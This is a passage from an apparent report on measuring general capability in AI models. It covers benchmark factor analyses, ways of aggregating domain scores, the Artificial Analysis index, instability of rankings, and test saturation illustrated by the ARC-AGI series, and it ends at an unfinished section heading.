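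Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores don't require any such thing. If every test draws on many small mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

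*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes the pattern. A large first component is evidence only for psychometric *g*.

The same question arises for language models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want them all and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a high general score would be good evidence of competence at an untested task in the deep world and poor evidence in the contingent world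 unless the developer had also worked on that task.

### A common factor in language models

The best-known early result comes from Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; revised version published in *Intelligence*, 2024). They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed apparent near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, well above the usual figure for humans.

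Part of the gap may come from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck had less influence on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The selection was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, five were mathematical, and none covered visual or spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this probably inflated the factor somewhat. They call it "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had learned in training.

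Those models are now old, and most were small. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 better-known models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because developers stop reporting results on old tests and early models were never run on the new ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main tests: MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

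Krakauer then grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using either all five tests or the four besides GPQA.

| Period | Models, four tests | First component, four tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
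| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not calculated |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging that separated depth of search from breadth of recall.

The last period has only four models, which is too few to show that the common factor has gone. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four tests, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models and four unrelated tests, it would average roughly 60% by chance alone, so 64% is about what one would expect if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer calls the result suggestive and says that it can't be confirmed statistically.

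The drop from 92% to 77% on five tests is based on seven models in each period, which is better but still few. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories pursuing different designs after a period when they all built larger versions of similar ones. Saturation could also have caused a drop. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models bunch together near the top of a test, luck and faulty items account for more of the remaining differences, so correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

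Krakauer also subtracted the first component and correlated the leftover scores on the five tests. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself forces the average to be around −0.25, whether or not the models make any trade-offs, because the tests have nearly equal weights in the first component and each model's leftover scores must therefore add up to about zero.

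Among the individual pairs, MATH and GPQA remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that difficult reasoning may be distinct from more routine step-by-step work.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Release date is the most obvious confounder. AI models from 2025 are better at nearly everything than models from 2019, so a table containing both will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores for the same reason, because older children have bigger feet and read better.

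Krakauer tested whether release date explains the common factor by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Models above the line on one benchmark tended to be above it on the others, so release date explains only part of the common factor.

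Model size has a similar effect. *AI Cartography*, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found that the general factor rises strongly and consistently with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a stand-in for size. An evaluator who finds the factor may therefore have rediscovered only which models are bigger, which the specifications would already show, although size could well cause broad improvement.

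Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same published tests. Both are far less true of the people in a psychologist's sample. Many public leaderboard entries are slightly altered versions of a few base models. Counting each one separately makes the results look more certain than they are and gives the most copied families too much influence. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original list for this reason.

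The first component also depends on which tests are included. Two of Krakauer's five tests cover mathematics and a third covers programming. In Epoch AI's analysis, at least half of the 12 benchmarks with the most weight in the first component test mathematics or programming. A first component drawn from such a set could largely reflect technical skill rather than general ability.

This bias can't be the whole explanation, because rankings from different kinds of tests are also correlated. In a separate comparison of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI notes that release dates partly inflate these figures. Even without correcting for that, a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other.

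### One factor, two or three

Studies disagree about how many factors explain models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI found that a first component explained about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and that a second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at computer tasks that take many steps but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which abilities rise together because developers work on all of them. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't also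 made its models exceptional at mathematics. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, as Anthropic's later formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

Before Ryan Burnell led the work on DeepMind's list of ten faculties, he, Hao and other colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method that copes better with small samples gave a similar grouping.

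These results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors in the 2023 study had correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 with one another, so another analyst could have put a general factor above them. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They rejected a single factor on its own, although it predicted unseen answers only slightly less well (0.90, against 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One factor is therefore reasonable for a rough summary, but explaining why two models differ requires more.

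The researchers who developed ADeLe's demand scales with Microsoft raise the more basic objection that the factors depend on which models and tests the analyst includes. Factor analysis can identify an ability only if the models differ in it, so an ability that nearly every model has, or nearly every model lacks, doesn't appear as a factor. This matters little for human populations, which change slowly, but it matters more for AI models because a new generation arrives every few months.

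The 2023 study shows how this could happen without any change in how the models work. Its sample included both models trained to follow instructions and models that could only continue a text. The instruction-trained models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain text prediction, which helped to separate those two factors. A sample of today's commercial models, nearly all trained to follow instructions, would lack that contrast. An analyst could also lose the language-modelling factor by leaving out the four text-prediction tests that defined it.

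This is a strong objection to treating factors as a description of what is inside a model. ADeLe avoids the problem because its abilities are defined in advance. But its developers overstate their case when they call it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged. A factor describes how models differ from one another, while a jagged profile usually describes how one model compares with people. If every model has the same gaps, one factor can still explain nearly all the differences between models.

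### What a strong common factor permits

Suppose four models take tests in four domains.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Negotiation | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 16% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 19% | 0% |

The first three tests correlate perfectly, so the first component explains 100% of the variation among them. The analyst has to leave out bookkeeping because its scores don't vary. Model D has the highest general score, yet it fails four out of five negotiation tasks and can't do any bookkeeping. The correlations are perfect because D is better than C at negotiation, and they would be the same if every negotiation score were 70 points higher.

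For this reason, a common factor can't show that any system is generally intelligent in the sense of being competent at most things. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to use "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations instead of a level of ability. Krakauer similarly argues that claims about approaching AGI should be about those correlations. This matches how psychologists use "general", but it makes generality a property of a group of models, so a single model tested alone could not have it even though a group of very weak models could.

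A strong factor justifies using a single score to compare models like those in the sample on tests like those in the suite. Ilić and Gignac give this as one of the main reasons to look for a factor. An evaluator can also use the factor to estimate a missing result or to drop some tests that add little.

Even for ranking models, the score is only roughly reliable. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's order with the order on their general factor, after allowing for other influences on the scores. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% were in the top 10% on the general factor, but only one was in the top 1%. Such a score could help someone narrow hundreds of models to a shortlist, but it would be a poor way to choose the best one.

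Scores on an unusual test may not correlate with the general score at all. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual reasoning test that required completing a three-by-three grid of shapes. The results had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this doesn't establish that the abilities are separate, but it is a reason not to infer a model's visual reasoning from its general score.

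Before publishing a single score, a designer should calculate correlations between domain scores, so that six mathematics tests count only once. The data should come from several dozen distinct models released within a short period. It also helps to check how well each domain's score can be predicted from the others. Any domain that the others predict badly needs its own score in the report.

Passing these checks wouldn't show that a system matches the median worker on at least 90 of 100 kinds of task. A strong common factor may make success on the untested kinds more likely, but only if they resemble the tested ones. The untested kinds are probably different, because designers tend to leave out tasks that are expensive to run or hard to judge.

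## Combining scores without hiding strengths and gaps

Suppose evaluators test three systems in five domains, scoring each from 0 to 100. All three systems average 60.

| Domain | Even | Specialist | Jagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 50 | 95 |
| Law | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Bookkeeping | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Negotiation | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The average of 60 doesn't help employers choose between the jagged system and the even one. An employer who needs a negotiator should avoid the jagged system, while one who needs a programmer would probably prefer it.

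### What each summary rewards

Other ways of combining the same scores put the systems in different orders, and each suits a different decision.

| Summary | Even | Specialist | Jagged | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 | Handing over equal numbers of separate jobs in every domain |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 57.4 | 45.7 | Projects that need success in every domain |
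| Harmonic mean | 60 | 55.6 | 30.2 | Equal workloads in every domain, when the scores are speeds |
| Minimum | 60 | 50 | 10 | Unsupervised work in which any kind of task may come up |
| Domains at 60 or above | 5 | 1 | 3 | Checking a claim of ordinary competence |
| Domains at 90 or above | 0 | 1 | 2 | Choosing which kinds of work to delegate |

If the scores are success rates and a company has 100 separate jobs in each domain, every system completes 300 of the 500 jobs. The average is then a good summary if the jobs are equally valuable and failures do no extra damage.

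The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. Suppose a project has one stage in each domain, every stage must succeed, and the stages are independent. The even system would complete 7.8% of such projects, the specialist 6.3% and the jagged system 2.0%. The geometric mean ranks the systems in the same order. It also rises more when a weak score improves than when a strong score improves by the same amount. Raising the jagged system's negotiation score from 10 to 15 adds 3.9 points to its geometric mean, while raising its mathematics score from 95 to 100 adds only 0.5, although either change adds one point to the average.

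The harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. If each score were the number of documents a system processed per hour, and each domain had 60 documents, the even system would finish in five hours. The jagged system would take almost ten hours, including six on negotiation.

The average also depends on the weights. If programming and mathematics counted for 30% each and the other domains shared the remaining 40%, the averages would be 60, 65 and 72.5.

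Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the first four summaries as cases of one formula. For *n* scores *sᵢ*, the formula is *M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*^*p*)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 gives the average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that the score doesn't depend on choosing a single *p*.

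For the three systems, this gives about 60, 57.5 and 45.5, almost the same as the geometric means. The effect is much larger on the domain scores from *A Definition of AGI*, where GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's combined score from 24% to about 36%, even though few memory tests could distinguish a score of 1% from one millionth.

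Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on different tests to match.

### Capability and generality

Two systems that both score 60 in every domain can still have different abilities. Suppose each domain's items are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. A system that solves every item up to difficulty 6 scores 60, and so does one that solves a random 60% of items at every level, but only the first can be trusted with any easy task.

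Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, distinguishes such systems using the curve *ψ*(*h*), the share of items at difficulty *h* that a system solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

The average difficulty of the solved items is *H* = *M*/Ψ, where *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*. If a system solves everything up to some limit and nothing beyond it, *H* is exactly half of Ψ. The spread *S* measures how far the system departs from that pattern, and generality Γ is its reciprocal:

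*S* = √((2*H* − Ψ)Ψ) = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

| System | Ψ | *M* | *H* | *S* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half of everything up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Both systems have a capability of 5, but the first system's success falls sharply at a known point, so its results are much easier to predict.

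The measure can also separate the three systems in the main example. Suppose each system solves the easiest items in a domain up to the level its score implies, so a system that scores 95 in mathematics solves every item up to difficulty 9.5. When the evaluator pools the domains, all three have a capability of 6. Their spreads are 0, 2 and 3.4, which gives generalities of infinity, 0.5 and 0.29.

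The calculation doesn't depend on how the domains are divided, so merging or splitting them doesn't change the result. It can also reveal a gap in an area that the designers didn't think to make a domain, although it doesn't show where the gap is.

Generality can rise when a system gets worse at everything, as can the score from the formula that Dhar and colleagues later proposed. One remedy is to calculate 1 − *S*²/(Ψ(*q* − Ψ)), where *q* is the highest difficulty tested. The result is 1 for a system with a perfectly sharp limit and 0 for any system with the same success rate at every level, however low. The three systems score 1, 0.83 and 0.50.

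The results also depend on how the evaluator measures difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. For example, they would change if the evaluator counted doublings of human working time instead of hours.

### A current index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5 launched on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its contents.

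| Category | Test | Contents | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks using business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source programs | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 command-line research tasks | 15% |
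| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 knowledge questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding made-up answers |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions refined from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

Tests with private items or answers make up 60% of the index's weight, which should limit contamination. The suite consists mainly of English text and has no separate test of social skills, so a model could negotiate badly without losing many points. The index also leaves out price and speed. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it, but Artificial Analysis also ranks the model as the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 per task.

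A test's influence on a combined score depends on its scale as well as its stated weight. AA-Briefcase, which has a stated weight of 15% in the index, produces Elo ratings, which have no natural zero or maximum. Raschka (2026) explains that the index subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A lead of 200 rating points therefore adds 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 3 points without changing the stated weight.

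The small tests also make the index less precise. One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of a point, about 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question. For a model that scores around 50% on the four coding and science tests, a different selection of similar items could move the index by up to about three points either way. Comparisons between models are usually more precise, because all the models are tested on the same items. Still, Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra at launch, 58 to 57, is weak evidence that it was better.

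An overall score can hide large differences between categories. In Raschka's breakdown, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, but 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Because the tests differ in difficulty, readers would have to compare the 13.0 with other models' science scores to judge the model's science ability.

Opposite changes can also cancel out within one test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But among the questions it didn't get right, it attempted an answer 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. The test's combined score stayed level, although someone using the model to look up facts might well prefer Fable 5. Under version 5's weights, the same changes would lower the index by about a quarter of a point.

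The index's components change often. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 less than eight weeks before version 5, so a score means little without a version number.

GDPx, a benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 domains, is another example of a total score that hides a gap. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering. The benchmark averages only about 19 tasks per domain, so a domain score near 50% could easily be wrong by 20 points.

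### Requiring every domain to pass

A worst-case index prevents strengths from hiding weaknesses. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning and memory, and uses a system's lowest test score in each family as its score for that family. A system with 95, 90 and 60 on three reasoning tests would get 60 for reasoning. To reach a given level, a system must meet that level's threshold in every family and still meet it when evaluators make controlled changes to the mix of tasks.

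If each domain in the three-system example counts as a family and the thresholds for levels 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 60 and 90, the even system reaches level 2 and the specialist reaches level 1. The jagged system reaches no level, although it is the best or joint best in three domains.

Adding a test can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, and with enough tests, nearly every system will fail something badly. More tests also increase the effect of chance on the lowest score. If a system's true level is 60 in every domain and each score has a standard error of 5, its lowest score will be about 54 on average with five domains and about 51 with 20. A faulty test, like the ones in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct repairs, could decide the result, so evaluators should check the lowest-scoring test carefully before publishing. Chojecki's proposal is theoretical and doesn't specify the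 thresholds or the tests.

### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Some benchmarks avoid averaging different kinds of scores by using only how the systems rank on each task. They calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins across all tasks. If ties count as half a win, the even system wins 65% of its comparisons, the jagged system 50% and the specialist 35%.

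A fourth system scores 80, 80, 20, 20 and 5. It is worse than the jagged system in every domain, but it beats the even system in programming and mathematics. Adding it to the comparison raises the jagged system's win rate to 67% and lowers the even system's to 63%, so the two swap places even though neither system's scores have changed.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain this with a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. No method that uses only each task's ranking can meet all these conditions:

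- No single task decides the order of every pair of models.
- If every task puts A above B, the final ranking does too.
- Adding or removing other models never changes the order of A and B.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, but averages have a similar weakness. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of the answers in each task's answer key with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task but should leave their order the same. They then searched for the combination of changes that altered the final ranking most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model could move 86% of the way from one end of the ranking to the other. When they kept at least half of each answer key, it could move 45% of the way. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks rank models more similarly, the largest move was 33%.

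The correlation between instability and disagreement between tasks was 0.96 across the benchmarks that use averages and 0.61 across those that use win rates. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a suite of diverse tasks tends to have an unstable ranking.

It is debatable whether such changes are irrelevant, because narrowing the gaps on a task has the same effect on the ranking as reducing its weight. If evaluators dropped negotiation from the three-system example, the averages would be 60, 62.5 and 72.5. The ranking depends on negotiation's weight because the systems' negotiation scores differ so much. A suite of near-identical tasks would give a more stable ranking but less information. When one general factor explains most of the differences between models, the tasks rank them similarly and the method of combining scores matters less.

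*BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation, lets designers measure the diversity and sensitivity of their own suites. Other work has tried to reduce disagreement between tasks. Zhang showed that some of it comes from uneven preparation, since training models before testing them increased agreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieved similar gains without a set of training examples.

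Different voting rules can also help. Copeland's rule ranks systems by how many rivals they beat on most tasks, and it keeps the even system first with or without the fourth system. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) found this rule less sensitive than averages to drops in scores, though adding systems can still change its rankings.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle in practice, because real results don't include every possible combination of rankings. The paper compares models on the 57 MMLU subjects, treating measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. Majority votes can form a cycle. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. But the votes gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

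The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy plus speed and length. So the conflict remains, because votes are most consistent when the metrics measure nearly the same thing. Many of the comparisons also involved only three to five models, and a long leaderboard would probably produce more circular rankings.

When there is no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they would publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 more had a clear winner and 18 gave a shortlist. In the three-system example, the jagged system ties with both of the others, so this method can't narrow the choice, which seems reasonable for systems with such different strengths.

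### A compact report

A short report can preserve the important differences by including four things:

- the score in each domain, with its uncertainty
- the number of domains that meet a standard chosen before testing
- the name and score of the lowest domain
- a separate register of peaks, for skills that may exceed those of experts

Suppose each domain in the example has 200 items, marked right or wrong. The report would look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

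| | Even | Specialist | Jagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 (53–67) | 100 (98–100) | 100 (98–100) |
| Mathematics | 60 (53–67) | 50 (43–57) | 95 (91–97) |
| Law | 60 (53–67) | 50 (43–57) | 60 (53–67) |
| Bookkeeping | 60 (53–67) | 50 (43–57) | 35 (29–42) |
| Negotiation | 60 (53–67) | 50 (43–57) | 10 (7–15) |
| Domains at 60 or above | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Lowest domain | All equal, 60 | Four equal, 50 | Negotiation, 10 |
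| Peaks to investigate | None | Programming | Programming, mathematics |

The two scores of 100 don't belong in the register of peaks yet, because the programming test may just have been too easy. An entry needs evidence from a harder test, such as a contest with experts or a set of open problems. The entry should also state the exact task, who the system was compared with, and how many attempts failed.

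The breadth count is sensitive to the choice of items. The even system barely meets the standard in all five domains, and a new set of items could easily put about half of those scores below 60. It is safer to count a domain as passed only if its whole interval is above the standard, and to list uncertain domains separately. The even system then has no clear passes and five uncertain domains, the specialist has one clear pass, and the jagged system has two clear passes and one uncertain domain. Settling the uncertain cases can take many items. A system with a success rate of 63% would need about 1,000 items in a domain before the interval excluded 60%.

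Evaluators should also retest the lowest domain on new items, since the lowest of several scores tends to be slightly too low.

*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains. With a standard of 90%, GPT-4 passes none of them and GPT-5 passes three. The lowest score is zero for both models, so reporting only that score would hide a large improvement. The full profile shows that GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one.

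The format works less well for Mistral Large 4. Science is the lowest of its four category scores, but the scores come without human baselines, so an evaluator can't count the categories in which the model matches a competent person. Filling in that line would require giving the same tests to people.

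## Replacing saturated tests while keeping results comparable

A capability profile can show only the differences its tests still detect, and many tests stop separating the leading systems within two years. Akhtar and colleagues rated 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months as saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the difference could be due to chance. To track progress over longer periods, evaluators have to keep replacing tests while still being able to compare new systems with old ones.

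### Recognizing a saturated test

The most visible sign of saturation is that the best scores become close to each other. In an Artificial Analysis ranking for Humanity's Last Exam, the top three entries scored 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%. On a test of 2,500 questions, the difference between two scores near 55% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could explain the whole 1.1-point spread. But the second and third entries were the same model, Claude Opus 5, at different effort settings. An evaluator should count each model once, because entries from the same model will nearly always score close together.

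Akhtar and colleagues calculate a saturation index, *S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. An *S* near 1 means that the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and they call 0.7 or above high saturation.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they treat a test with *n* items as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best system scores 92% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 88%. With all 400 items, the standard error is 2.1 points and *S* is 0.03, which is low. With √400 = 20 items, the standard error is 9.5 points and *S* is 0.84, which is high. When they used the real number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. Their count of 29 saturated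 benchmarks out of 60 is therefore much less reliable than their ranking. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error.

When each system's answers to individual items are available, comparing them item by item can measure the gap between systems more precisely than comparing overall scores. Suppose two systems both score about 92% on 1,000 items. The first is right on 14 items that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 6 that the first gets wrong, so the gap is 0.8 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. But the systems differ on only 20 items, and the standard error based on those is about 0.45 points. A test that looks saturated when the scores are treated as independent can therefore still provide fairly good evidence of a difference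 between the systems.

Wrong answer keys also limit how high a score can go. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a system that knows every answer scores about 94%, so systems at 92% and 93% have almost nothing left to gain. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified had a similar effect. To estimate the limit, experts can recheck the items that all the strongest systems fail, starting with those where the systems all give the same answer. A score well above the limit suggests that the system has seen the faulty answers.

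### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2027

The ARC-AGI series shows how fast this can happen even when designers work hard to prevent it.

| Version | Main addition | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (early 2025) | Puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context | 3% (May 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
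| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal | 0.51% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-4 (planned for early 2027) | Tasks that require new ideas | | |

In the first version of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Progress was slow for years. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that the 2020 contest winner scored 20% by searching for a short program that fit the examples.

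The second version kept the grids and made the rules harder to find by search. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people wrote every puzzle, and each follows a different logic, so a system can't learn one rule and reuse it. ARC Prize reports that by the end of 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54% at $30. The winning score in the offline contest, where entrants have little computing power, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

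*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) introduced the series' first interactive test, which ARC Prize describes as covering exploration, working out how the game works, choosing goals and carrying out plans. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the best verified score at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own settings for managing a long conversation. In a similar run at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

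Models took about five years to reach a high score on the first version of ARC-AGI, less than two on the second, and six months on the third. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in budget and harness. Companies also had more reason to work on the later versions, since all four leading American laboratories were reporting ARC-AGI scores by the end of 2025. But most of the acceleration is probably real, because the third version required more than the first and models still reached a high score sooner.

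Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the harness. The leading models score near 100% with their companies' own settings, but in Faisal's figures their scores on the standard harness still span 31 points.

### A saturated test and a solved ability

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 do not show that abstract reasoning is solved. One contest entry, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial score of a year earlier, set by Claude Opus 4.5, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. Few people would conclude that so small a model reasons nearly as well as Opus 4.5 did.

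*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a larger system that scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. The system used separate agents to write and test programs for each puzzle, another agent to revise their answers, and extra training for the task. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices combined, rather than to any single one. Only some of that engineering would help with problems other than ARC puzzles.

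An evaluator who suspects that systems have mastered an ability can test it with new items in a different format. If scores stay high, the saturation probably reflects real ability, but if they collapse, the systems had mastered only the original test. ARC Prize acknowledges this limit in its own benchmark and does not treat Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

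The fourth version targets what Faisal's report calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require a new idea. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Scoring will probably be harder, because it is easier for a program to check whether a player has won a game than whether an invention is good.

### An index that replaced all its tests

Artificial Analysis has renewed its Intelligence Index even faster. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In June, the company switched to harder versions of its command-line and customer service tests. In September, it retired the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated. By the end of October, it had replaced, revised or removed all ten tests in the January index. Only four of them had successors in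 version 5: Terminal-Bench, CritPt, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam.

This kept the index useful for choosing among current models, but made scores from different versions impossible to compare directly. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with a score of 63 in August. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 58 when version 5 launched in October. Plotting both scores on one graph would make it look as if Anthropic's models had got worse.

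Small changes to a test can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis uses language models as graders, and it had to replace two of them in the first half of 2026 because their makers had withdrawn them. It also found that one coding test was failing correct programs for running longer than 60 seconds, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and graded the answers again. Regrading is the best remedy when the fault is in the grading, but it only works if the evaluator has kept every system's answers.

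### Ways to renew a test

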